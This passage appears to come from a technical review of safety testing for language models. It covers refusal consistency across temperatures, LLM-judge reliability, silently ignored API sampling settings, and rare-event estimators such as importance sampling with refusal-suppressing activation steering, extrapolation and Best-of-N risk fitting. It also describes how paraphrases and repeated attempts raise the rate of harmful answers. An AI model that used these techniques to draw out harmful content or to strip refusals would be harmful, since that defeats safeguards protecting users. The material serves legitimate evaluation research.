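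Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at temperature 1. That is about half the average over all temperatures, which other totals in the paper imply was about 6%. These results therefore don't show that a higher temperature makes the models more harmful.

A model can become both less consistent and less compliant at a higher temperature. For example, it might answer a request five times out of five at temperature 0 but only three times out of five at temperature 1. If it refuses a request five times out of five at temperature 0 and four times out of five at temperature 1, it has become less consistent but may have become more compliant. The average change in compliance therefore depends on the mix of requests. Howard and colleagues sampled only prompts that their models refused under greedy decoding, so any change of outcome had to be away from refusal. Larsen's set had no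 such restriction.

Larsen suggests that sampling at temperature 1 produced less coherent answers, which failed to provide what the user had asked for. This is hard to check because the judge could only label an incoherent answer as a refusal, partial or compliant. With top-p and top-k switched off, the models could sample even very unlikely tokens, and answers of up to 512 tokens left many chances for errors. But temperature 1 leaves the model's distribution unmodified, and incoherence would have to spoil about half of the otherwise compliant answers to explain the whole fall, which seems like a lot.

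Incoherence doesn't always increase with temperature either. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) labelled gibberish separately and found it in 6.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's answers at temperature 0. The model's total failure rate, which includes gibberish, fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. Other failures made up only about 2 points of the 8, so a decline in gibberish must account for at least 3 points of the roughly 5-point fall. One possible cause is that greedy decoding can get a model stuck in repetitive text, as Holtzman and colleagues described.

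Copyright requests may explain part of Larsen's result. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found 112 about copyright. Their mean SSI was 0.568, compared with 0.862 for the 118 hacking requests and 0.990 for the 15 self-harm requests. 89.3% of the copyright requests were unstable, and 45.9% of the answers to them complied. Larsen interprets this to mean that models are unsure whether reproducing protected text is harmful at all.

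If the models complied with 45.9% of the copyright requests, those requests alone would contribute about 5.9 percentage points to the overall compliance rate, or nearly all of it. A model that recites a text at temperature 1 is more likely to get words wrong, and a judge might label the answer partial. That would lower the compliance rate without making the model any more cautious about crime or violence. Counting the three labels at each temperature, separately for copyright and other requests, would test this guess.

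The category figures need some caution. Copyright, hacking and misinformation together would contain about 132 unstable requests, more than the paper's total of about 125 for Llama 3.1 8B under its original judge. Either Larsen counted some requests in more than one category or the category figures come from a different set of labels. The pattern is still strong enough that testers should report copyright requests separately.

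### How much the judge matters

Larsen first used Llama 3.1 70B to judge Llama 3.1 8B, then relabeled all 70,080 answers with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, so that no model judged another from its own family. Both judges labeled the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and they agreed on 89.1% of the 35,005 usable pairs of labels.

Most of the answers were refusals, so two judges would agree often even if they assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

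$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Here $p_e$ is about 71.2%, so $\kappa = (0.891 - 0.712)/(1 - 0.712)$, or 0.62. Zero would be chance and 1 would be perfect agreement. By a common convention 0.62 counts as substantial, which is the word Larsen uses.

For a safety test, 0.62 leaves a lot of room for error. Llama 70B labeled 5.6% of these answers as compliance, while Haiku labeled 8.3%, about 1.5 times as many. Haiku called 940 answers compliant that Llama 70B called refusals, and the reverse happened only 6 times, so these disagreements don't involve the partial category. Without human labels, the study can't show which judge was right.

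For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate over all 20 answers was 27.3% with Haiku, the stricter judge, and 32% with Llama 70B. When Larsen kept only the answers on which the judges agreed, the average flip rate for the two tested models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating the drop as judge error, because this filter also removes answers that really are borderline.

A judge model can also give the same answer different labels. Larsen ran the judge, Haiku, at its default temperature of 1 and looked for requests whose five greedy answers were identical to the byte. Any flip on these requests must come from the judge. It gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such requests for Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The Qwen model had 81 flips at temperature 0, so at least 9 of them came from the judge. If its other requests had the same error rate, judge noise alone would produce about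 51 flips, well over half of the total. The temperature-0 column in the table above is therefore a poor measure of how much the models themselves vary.

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) tested adversarial prompts on models of up to 70 billion parameters. It found that the judge's temperature changed measured success rates more than the target model's temperature did. Raising the target's temperature did not consistently raise or lower them.

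The simplest remedy is to run the judge at temperature 0, if it allows that, and to rerun part of the test with nothing changed. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) uses such reruns to measure the smallest difference a test can detect. In its reruns, only 12% to 58% of greedy answers were identical, depending on the model, but just 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed, and the changes nearly canceled out in the averages. A difference of one or two points between temperatures may therefore be noise, even with a large set of requests.

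The labels also need a definition that fits the purpose. The judge in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* counts irrelevant answers as refusals, so garbled text would tend to make a model look safer. Broadwater counts gibberish as a failure, so the same text would make the model look worse. A judge that only searches for refusal phrases can overcount successful jailbreaks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes 50 requests with 100 answers each, where a phrase search found an apparent success for every request. Manual inspection, which the paper calls informal, found a success for about 42% of the requests.

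### How many answers per request

Larsen estimated how often the majority label in a small sample of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to a request matches the label for the full set. The full-set label is the most common label among all the answers to that request at a given temperature, or among all 20 answers when the temperatures are pooled. The table shows how often the two labels matched.

| Answers sampled | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | Pooled |
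|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |

Pooling answers across temperatures gave 96.3% agreement with five answers and 97.8% with ten. For agreement above 97%, Larsen recommends one answer if the test runs at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, five at 0.7 or 1, and ten if it pools temperatures.

These numbers overstate the reliability of small samples, because each sample is part of the set of five answers it is compared with. A sample of all five always agrees perfectly. Even if each answer were equally likely to get either of two labels, a single answer would match the majority of five about 69% of the time. The recommendation of five seeds at high temperatures therefore reflects the size of the experiment, and a study with 50 seeds might have recommended more.

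The majority label is also a poor target for many safety questions because it hides less common answers. If a model refuses a request 11 times out of 20 and complies 9 times, the majority label is still a refusal. Three answers are usually enough to learn what a model normally does with a request, but they reveal little about rare failures. If a model complies 5% of the time, there is about an 86% chance that none of the three answers will comply. Some requests need thousands of samples before a harmful answer appears.

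### Larger models and reasoning models

Larsen's paper is a single-author preprint, and its largest model has 12 billion parameters. Its results may not hold for larger models or different kinds of training.

The nearest thing to a replication is also by a single author. Broadwater tested four models: GPT-4o, a hosted commercial model; GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model; Qwen 2.5 7B; and Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model. The test used about 90 requests from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark that sorts requests by type of risk. Broadwater collected 100 answers to each request at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Failure rates hardly changed with temperature, except for GPT-OSS-20B's, which fell as temperature rose.

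This agrees with Larsen that a higher temperature doesn't reliably produce more harmful answers to ordinary requests. It doesn't test the finding about consistency, because the average can stay flat while individual requests switch labels in both directions. Broadwater found that every model had fewer failure-free requests with repeated sampling than with three answers each, as expected when each request has more chances to fail.

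The choice of requests affected the failure rate more than temperature did. In a calibration run on a separate set of requests, Gemma 3N's failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. On the main set at temperature 0, its failure rate was at least 14.1%, counting only non-refusals.

Neither study includes a current frontier model. Outside testers couldn't repeat the experiment on several of Anthropic's models, because the API no longer lets them set a temperature.

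### When a setting has no effect

Like Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 rejects any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, the API returns a 400 error (invalid request). Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* also lists sampling parameters among the settings that return an error. Many developers reach these models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to various providers. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same parameters as "silently ignored", and the request still succeeds. OpenRouter's documentation describes the same behavior for Claude Opus 4.7.

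Suppose a tester runs Claude Sonnet 5 at Larsen's four temperatures through OpenRouter. The script runs without errors, but all four sets of answers come from the default temperature. The refusal and flip rates are about the same in each set, so the tester concludes that the model's refusals are robust to temperature. The tester could not tell from the results that the temperature never changed. If the tester sent the same requests directly to Anthropic, all those with a non-default temperature would fail.

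Client software can hide the failure too. LiteLLM's *Drop Unsupported Params* describes a library that provides a common interface to different providers' APIs. By default, the library raises an error when a model doesn't support a parameter, but it has an option to remove the parameter and send the request anyway. Type checking may not catch the problem, because most of Anthropic's client libraries still define the fields for older models, as Anthropic notes. Recent versions of its Python library no longer define them and raise an error before sending the request.

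If an API returns an error for any non-default temperature, a test script that counts empty answers as refusals would report a 100% refusal rate at each of those temperatures.

To check whether the temperature setting works, testers can send the model a harmless request with many reasonable answers, such as a request to invent a short sentence, 50 times at each temperature. If the setting works, the answers should be nearly uniform at temperature 0 and much more varied at 1. If they vary equally at every temperature, the service is probably ignoring the setting. Testers can check the seed setting by confirming that repeating a seed mostly reproduces an answer and that using a new one usually changes it.

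Broadwater's companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), includes a related check that each combination of request and temperature had 100 unique samples. This helps catch missing or duplicated answers, but it can't show that the temperature changed. If "unique" refers to the wording, 100 different texts at temperature 0 would be a reason to suspect that the temperature hadn't changed.

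Services that forward requests also complicate repeated tests, because the same model name may lead to different hosts. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* explains that, by default, the service makes a weighted random choice among the better providers and sends retries to the remaining ones. Hosts may run a model in different number formats, so a tester could mistake a difference between hosts for an effect of the seed. The same page describes options for fixing the provider and turning off fallbacks. Another option, require_parameters, excludes providers that don't support every parameter in the request. By default, those providers would still receive the request and ignore the settings they don't support.

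The log should also record why each answer ended and which model wrote it. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, a safety classifier can decline a request, and the API then returns a stop reason of "refusal". If the developer has turned on automatic fallback, Anthropic retries some of these requests on Claude Sonnet 5. Without these two fields, a tester might attribute the classifier's refusal to the model, or an answer to the wrong model.

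Where an API offers no temperature setting, testers can still repeat each request at the default and report the spread. Dai and Fan (2026) did this for a counting task in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, repeating part of their measurement five times on nine models without temperature control and, for comparison, on one with its temperature set to 0. For refusals, this measures how consistent the model is as users receive it, but it can't show what a different temperature would do.

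## Estimating how often one request gets a harmful answer

Larsen collected 20 answers per request. A sample of that size can show that a model is inconsistent, but it will nearly always miss a harmful answer that comes up once in 10,000 draws. A tester needs the query risk $Q(c)$ to describe such cases. This is the chance that the judge labels one sampled answer to the request $c$ as harmful.

A greedy test can't measure query risk, because the greedy answer depends only on which token ranks first at each step. Suppose every reply in the toy model that opens with the answering token is harmful. At temperature 1, the query risk is 47.5% for a logit gap of 0.1, 1.8% for a gap of 4, and about 0.0006% for a gap of 12. Greedy decoding refuses in all three cases. It can refuse even when the query risk is above 50%. For example, if one refusing token has a probability of 40% and three answering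 tokens have 20% each, the refusing token ranks first, but sampling picks an answering token 60% of the time.

The obvious alternative is direct sampling, also called naive Monte Carlo, which means drawing $N$ answers and counting the harmful ones. The relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{NQ}$, where $Q$ is the query risk, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 harmful answers. At a query risk of one in 10,000, that means about a million draws for a single request. If none of the $N$ answers is harmful, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the query risk is below about $3/N$.

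### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues used large-scale direct sampling to see what tests with greedy decoding miss. They took the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, added no jailbreak text, and drew 10,000 answers to each from five open-weight models at temperature 1. The judge was a small model that StrongREJECT's developers had fine-tuned for the purpose. It scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted 0.75 or more as harmful.

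| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column shows roughly how many requests have a query risk above one in 10,000. A request with a risk of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 draws, while a request with a risk of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance. The result for Llama-3.1-8B therefore doesn't mean that the model is likely to answer three quarters of these requests harmfully when a user asks once.

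The number of answers sampled per request also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied under greedy decoding. On a subset of 100 requests with 100 answers each, Qwen gave at least one harmful answer to 17% of the requests and Llama to 11%. Angell and colleagues report that the order reversed after 1,000 answers per request, and by 10,000 Llama was about ten percentage points worse. Qwen apparently has more requests with a moderate chance of a harmful answer and Llama more with a small chance, so which model is safer depends on how many times users will repeat a request.

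### Importance sampling

Direct sampling spends nearly all of its draws on refusals. Importance sampling draws from a different model, called the proposal, that produces harmful answers more often, and then corrects for the difference. Write $p(x \mid c)$ for the probability of answer $x$ under the target model, $q(x \mid c)$ for its probability under the proposal, and $h(x;c)$ for the judge's label, 1 for harmful and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ changes nothing:

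$$Q(c) = \sum_x p(x \mid c)\,h(x;c) = \sum_x q(x \mid c)\,\frac{p(x \mid c)}{q(x \mid c)}\,h(x;c)$$

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the proposal. With $k$ such draws, the estimate is

$$\hat{Q}(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\,h(x_i;c)$$

Each draw is weighted by $p/q$, so an answer that the proposal produces 500 times as often as the target counts for 1/500. The estimate is correct on average for any proposal that can produce every harmful answer the target can, but how much it varies from run to run depends on the proposal.

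Suppose the target has only three possible answers, a refusal and two harmful ones, and a query risk of 0.1%.

| Answer | Probability under the target | Under a good proposal | Weight | Under a bad proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.9% | 50% | not used | 50% | not used |
| Harmful answer A | 0.02% | 10% | 0.002 | 49.9% | 0.0004 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.08% | 40% | 0.002 | 0.1% | 0.8 |

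With the good proposal, about 50 of 100 draws are harmful, and each has a weight of 0.002. The estimate is $50 \times 0.002 / 100 = 0.001$, which is correct, and its standard error is 10% of that value. Direct sampling would need about 100,000 draws to be as precise.

The bad proposal produces harmful answers just as often, but rarely answer B. In about 90% of runs of 100 draws, B never appears and the estimate is near 0.0002, a fifth of the true value. In most of the other runs, B appears once and adds $0.8/100 = 0.008$, which makes the estimate about eight times the true value. The average over many runs is still correct, but a single run is unreliable.

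Yang, Mittal and colleagues call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). A common warning sign is a low effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, where $w$ are the weights of the harmful draws. In the example, it falls from about 50 to about 1 when B appears once but stays at about 50 when B is missing, so it gives no warning in the runs whose estimates are too low.

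The weights are harder to control for long answers because each answer's weight is a product with one factor per token, $\prod_t p_t/q_t$. Yang and colleagues note that modest differences at single steps can accumulate into very uneven weights. For example, a ratio of 1.02 at each of 300 tokens gives a weight of about 380.

### How Angell and colleagues built their proposals

For the proposal, Angell and colleagues used the target model with activation steering, which altered its internal activations during generation so that it refused less. Stronger steering produced more harmful answers but moved the proposal further from the target, which made the weights more uneven. They limited this in two ways.

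One method was to mix the steered model's probabilities with the target's at every step. If the target's share of the mixture is $\alpha$, no token can contribute a ratio above $1/\alpha$. This bound is weak for a whole answer because the ratios multiply. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the limit after 20 tokens is about a million. The other method was to use the steered model for only the first few tokens and then switch back to the target. Every later ratio is exactly 1, so the weight depends only on the early ratios. If a model's refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens, as Qi and colleagues argue, changing only those tokens should be enough to make harmful answers common.

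The researchers used 10% of the requests to search for the steering strength, mixture and switching point that brought the proposal closest to the ideal one. The ideal proposal would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target. The researchers then used one proposal per model for all requests.

The paper compared estimates from 1,000 draws with the rates from 10,000 direct draws, and the two were close for most requests. It reports that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer draws than direct sampling, and gives the example of estimating a risk of about one in 10,000 from 500 draws. At that risk, 500 direct draws would produce no harmful answers in 95% of runs. The method also worked for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and for invented facts, each tested on 20 harmless but leading requests. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was the rarer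 of the two.

Cheap estimates also let the researchers measure how much the wording of a request matters. They had Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, with no attempt at a jailbreak. The estimated risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4 it went from about one in a million to 19% under the worst paraphrase. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, so the researchers checked by direct sampling. With 100 answers per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the worst paraphrase for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. A query risk therefore belongs to one exact text and says little about the risk of the same question in other words. (The paper also forecasts the worst risk among unseen requests, which is a different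 problem.)

### When the estimates become unreliable

Direct sampling is least able to check the method at very low risks, where the method would be most useful. Angell and colleagues left out every request that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 direct draws, which removed 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B and 73% for Phi-4. The reference values for the remaining requests can also be inaccurate. A request with a true risk of one in 100,000 has a 10% chance of getting into the comparison, and if it does, its reference value is at least one in 10,000, or ten times the true risk. Even with ten harmful answers in 10,000 draws, an estimate of 0.1%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. The evidence for the 10 to 20 times saving therefore comes from risks of roughly one in 10,000 and above. The paper also lists estimates as small as $5 \times 10^{-12}$, which are too small to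 confirm by direct sampling.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, reran the method and got much worse results. They used StrongREJECT requests, Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 draws, and averaged five runs. The estimates were off by 31% for disinformation, 44% for hate and harassment, and 129% for illegal goods. They were promoting a competing method, and judging by their own results, the proposal was probably poorly tuned. On the disinformation requests it produced harmful answers in 2.3% of draws, compared with 2.6% for the unaltered model, so it couldn't reduce the number of draws needed.

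Their second test is harder to dismiss because the proposal often produced the output they were looking for. They estimated how often a tiny model that writes children's stories would produce a toxic one from a given opening. This happened about once in 80,000 draws from the model, while 45% of the proposal's draws were toxic. Yet over 40 runs of 14,336 draws each, the estimates had a standard deviation about three times the true value, slightly more than direct sampling should have with the same number of draws. A proposal that often produces harmful answers can still give unreliable estimates, as the bad proposal in the example above also shows.

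Liu and colleagues' method generates many answers at once with the original model, without a proposal. It pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished texts into groups. It then copies texts in the more promising groups, drops some from crowded ones, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. The estimate is correct on average however the groups are chosen. On the StrongREJECT requests, its errors were 14%, 16% and 26%. Five runs of direct sampling would have standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%, so the test doesn't show a gain over it. On the story task, the best versions were about as accurate as direct sampling with twice as many draws.

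Yang and colleagues report much larger efficiency gains for much rarer events. They trained the model's weights to produce the proposal and tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. On their most easily verified events with probabilities below $10^{-7}$, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the compute for training. On GPT-2, 128 draws per estimate still left a 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16, which can be accurate enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million. The researchers chose events whose true probability they could establish independently, such as the presence of certain tokens, but the true probability of a harmful answer can't be established that way.

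All of this concerns single answers from models without a chain of thought. Angell and colleagues give a formula for reasoning models in which the weight covers both the chain of thought and the answer, but they didn't test it. The weight for a chain of several thousand tokens would have several thousand factors unless the proposal switched back to the target early.

### Judge errors over many draws

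Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, independently each time. A tester who draws 10,000 answers to a request that the model always refuses would have a 63% chance ($1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000}$) of seeing at least one flag. Errors this rare could therefore produce most of the rise that Angell and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B. They list fallible judges as a limitation, but they don't report the judge's false-positive rate or correct for it.

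The paper's own results rule out the simplest version of this objection. Only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B had at least one flagged answer in 10,000. Even if all those flags were wrong, a uniform error rate could be no higher than about one in 50,000. Correcting for that rate would reduce Llama-3.1-8B's figure from 74.0% to about 68%. So the finding that many requests get a harmful answer from Llama on rare occasions probably holds. The Olmo figure is less secure, because that error rate could explain all of it.

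This argument assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often on both models, which may not be true. Llama might word its refusals in ways the judge tends to misread. Errors may also cluster on certain requests, since a judge that misreads a stock phrase will misread it each time the same request produces it. Clustering would put the wrong flags on fewer requests, making the count of affected requests more trustworthy, but it would inflate the risk estimates for those few.

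For a single request, let $s$ be the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The rate of flags is

$$Q_{\text{flagged}} = sQ + f(1-Q)$$

If the query risk $Q$ is one in 100,000, and the judge flags 90% of harmful answers ($s$) and one in 10,000 harmless ones ($f$), about 92% of its flags are wrong. More draws don't help, because the estimate converges to the wrong value. A tester should not report a query risk below the judge's false-positive rate.

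Importance sampling has the same bias on average, but with a good judge the bias comes from the occasional run in which a refusal is wrongly flagged. In the three-answer example, a refusal has a weight of about 2 under either proposal, but it normally adds nothing to the estimate because its label is 0. Wrongly flagging one refusal among 100 draws would add 0.02 to the estimate, 20 times the true risk. Inspecting the draws with the largest weights would catch the error.

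Reading the flagged answers is also the best way to deal with false positives in direct sampling. There are few to read, since the doubtful requests are those with only one or two flags in 10,000 answers. Measuring the false-positive rate takes more work. To show with 95% confidence that it is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 answers known to be harmless, none of which is flagged.

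A tester may also want to change the definition of harm after sampling. In an example from the paper, an answer that scored 0.75 first warned that the requested act was illegal, then gave steps it labeled as general. Some testers would not count that as harmful. They can apply a new judge to stored answers from direct sampling, but doing so with importance sampling is riskier because the researchers tuned the proposal to the old definition. When Liu and colleagues broadened the definition of a toxic story in this way, Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate that was 58% too low.

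### Why the estimates do not carry over to a service with top-p

Angell and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, and their formulas use the target model's full distribution. Many services apply top-p sampling, which can raise or lower the query risk, even to zero.

Two requests can each have a one in 10,000 risk of a harmful answer but be affected differently by top-p sampling. In the first, the whole risk comes from a single opening token with a probability of 0.01%, after which a harmful answer is nearly certain. Setting top-p to 0.95 removes that token, so the risk falls to zero. In the second, a harmful answer requires four successive choices, and at each the model has a 90% chance of turning to a refusal and a 10% chance of going on. Because 90% is below the 95% threshold, top-p keeps both options every time and the risk stays at one in 10,000. A tester can't tell from the estimate which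 case applies.

Truncation can also raise the risk. Rescaling multiplies the probability of each surviving token by up to 1/0.95, so a sequence of 20 surviving tokens can become up to 2.8 times as likely. Removing very unlikely tokens also prevents some answers from becoming garbled, and a judge is more likely to label a coherent answer as harmful.

It is better to repeat the estimate under the service's own settings than to reweight the stored answers to match the truncated probabilities. Reweighting gives a weight of zero to any answer that contains even one removed token. If top-p removes 2% of the probability at a typical step, fewer than 2% of 200-token answers keep a nonzero weight. The repeated estimate should also include the service's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), which changes the probabilities too.

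### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, replace the weights with a trend line. ("Rollout" is their word for a sampled answer.) They use Qwen 3 4B and a version of it that has lost most of its refusals, and blend the two models' logits at every step:

$$z(\alpha) = \alpha\, z_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{less safe}}$$

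The blended model is the same as the original model at $\alpha = 1$. The method measures how often the blended model complies at values of $\alpha$ where compliance is common enough to count, fits a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, and reads off the line's value at $\alpha = 1$.

An example with a single token shows why a straight line is plausible. Suppose the refusing token leads the answering token by 4 logits in the original model and trails it by 2 in the less safe one, so the gap in the blend is $6\alpha - 2$. The answering token then has a probability of 26.9% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 7.6% at $\alpha = 0.75$. A line through the logarithms of these two probabilities predicts 2.1% at $\alpha = 1$, where the true value is 1.8%. The prediction is close because the logarithm of a small probability is almost exactly minus the gap, which is linear in $\alpha$. A real answer has many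 tokens and many possible wordings, so the line might bend. The researchers say that the relation is empirical and may not hold in other settings.

The figure of 30 comes from a test of how well each method ranks requests, not how accurately it estimates their rates. The researchers took the HarmBench requests to which the model never complied in 100 answers, and divided them into those with at least one compliant answer in 100,000 and those with none. They then used AUROC to measure how well each method's estimates separated the two groups. Their method matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so a method whose estimates were all ten times too high would have scored the same. The result supports using the method to pick out requests that need more sampling, but gives little reason to trust its estimated rate for a particular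 request.

The result comes from one small model. The post also reports that the method beat importance sampling, but that baseline sampled directly from the less safe model, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to keep weights even. The post gives no false-positive rate for its judge, GPT-5.4-mini. Over 100,000 draws, even a rate of one in 100,000 would put 63% of perfectly safe requests in the wrong group.

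An importance-sampling estimate is noisy but converges on the flagged rate with more draws. If the true curve isn't straight, extrapolation has an error that more draws won't remove.

### Wu and Hilton's version of the problem

Work on such estimates began with random inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) estimates how often a random input makes a given rare token the model's next token under greedy decoding, which always gives the same output for the same input. Query risk is defined for a fixed input and varying outputs, so the paper's numbers can't be compared with those above.

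The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers, eight input distributions, and target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few for direct sampling to find most of the targets. Two methods used importance sampling to search for inputs likely to produce the target token. The others, called activation extrapolation, fitted a distribution to the model's logits or last internal activations and estimated the probability from its tail. Importance sampling did better, although results varied widely between input distributions.

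The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the work was done, is nevertheless more interested in activation extrapolation, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find even one example of the rare output. In ARC's example, a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. A harmful behavior that appears only under conditions a tester can't construct would be just as hard to sample. ARC acknowledges that single tokens and inputs made of independent random tokens are unrealistic. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) continues this work with a sampling method that searches the space of a model's activations.

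### What access each method needs

| Method | Access to the model |
|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Text of the answers only |
| Importance sampling by Angell and colleagues | Weights, to steer the model, and token probabilities under both target and proposal |
| Trained proposal by Yang and colleagues | Weights that the tester can retrain |
| Copying and dropping unfinished answers (Liu and colleagues) | A way to continue unfinished answers; internal activations for the better version |
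| Extrapolation by Pernice and Aranguri | Logits of the model and of a less safe variant at every step |
| Importance sampling over inputs by Wu and Hilton | Weights, to compute gradients |

A developer can use any of these methods on its own model, and usually has less safe versions of it left over from training. An outside tester of a hosted model can normally use only the first method. If 10,000 sampled answers are all harmless, that supports a claim that the risk is below about three in 10,000 for that wording and those settings. Showing that the risk is ten times lower takes ten times as many answers. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposals might need only prefill and the model's output probabilities, in which case outside auditors could use importance sampling through any API that offers both.

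## Estimating the risk from many attempts and many users

A query risk describes one request sent once. If a user sends the same request $N$ times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

where $p$ is the query risk and $(1-p)^N$ is the chance that all $N$ answers are harmless. A query risk of 1.8% gives a 60% chance of at least one harmful answer in 50 tries. When $Np$ is small, the result is close to $Np$, so a request with a risk of one in 10,000 has about a 1% chance of a harmful answer in 100 tries.

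For a whole set of requests, testers report ASR@N, the attack success rate at $N$ attempts. This is the share of harmful requests that get at least one harmful answer in $N$ tries. If the set has $K$ requests with query risks $p_1$ to $p_K$, the expected value is

$$\text{ASR@}N = 1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(1-p_i)^N$$

### Why an average query risk misleads

The first formula works with the average query risk only if every request has the same risk. Suppose two sets of 100 requests both have an average risk of 1.8%. In the first set, every request has that risk. In the second, ten requests have a risk of 17% and the other ninety have a risk of 0.11%.

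| Attempts per request | ASR@N, equal risks | ASR@N, unequal risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 50 | 60% | 15% |
| 200 | 97% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 70% |

In the second set, the ten risky requests soon produce a harmful answer, and further attempts on them add nothing to ASR@N. Most of the other ninety take hundreds of attempts to produce one. Calculating ASR@N from the average risk therefore overestimates it whenever risks differ between requests and users try more than once.

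Testers can instead estimate each request's risk separately, but with small samples this causes the opposite error. A request with a risk of one in 1,000 has a 90% chance of producing no harmful answer in 100 attempts. The tester would then record a risk of zero and predict that the request will never produce a harmful answer, although it has a 63% chance of producing one within 1,000 attempts.

### Fitting a distribution of risks

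Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, address both errors with a method called SABER. It estimates how the risks vary across the whole set, so a request's predicted risk doesn't depend only on its own few attempts. The tester makes $n$ attempts at each request and counts the harmful answers. SABER assumes that the query risks follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to

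$$p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets the shape near zero, and a smaller $\alpha$ means that more requests have a very low risk. If the risks follow this distribution, the probability of $k$ harmful answers in $n$ attempts is

$$\Pr(k) = \binom{n}{k}\frac{B(k+\alpha,\;n-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. SABER picks the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts most likely. A request with no harmful answers then counts as evidence of a low risk, but not of a zero risk.

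The last step is to average $(1-p)^N$ over the fitted distribution, which gives the share of requests with no harmful answer after $N$ attempts. For large $N$,

$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This is a power law: every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the remaining share by $10^{-\alpha}$. After $N$ attempts, the requests still without a harmful answer are mostly those with a risk below about $1/N$, and under a Beta distribution the share of such requests shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. A larger $\alpha$ therefore means that ASR@N approaches 100% faster. One passage in the paper states the reverse, but the formula is clear.

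Feng and colleagues' preferred version, the anchored formula, uses the measured ASR@n to remove the constant:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

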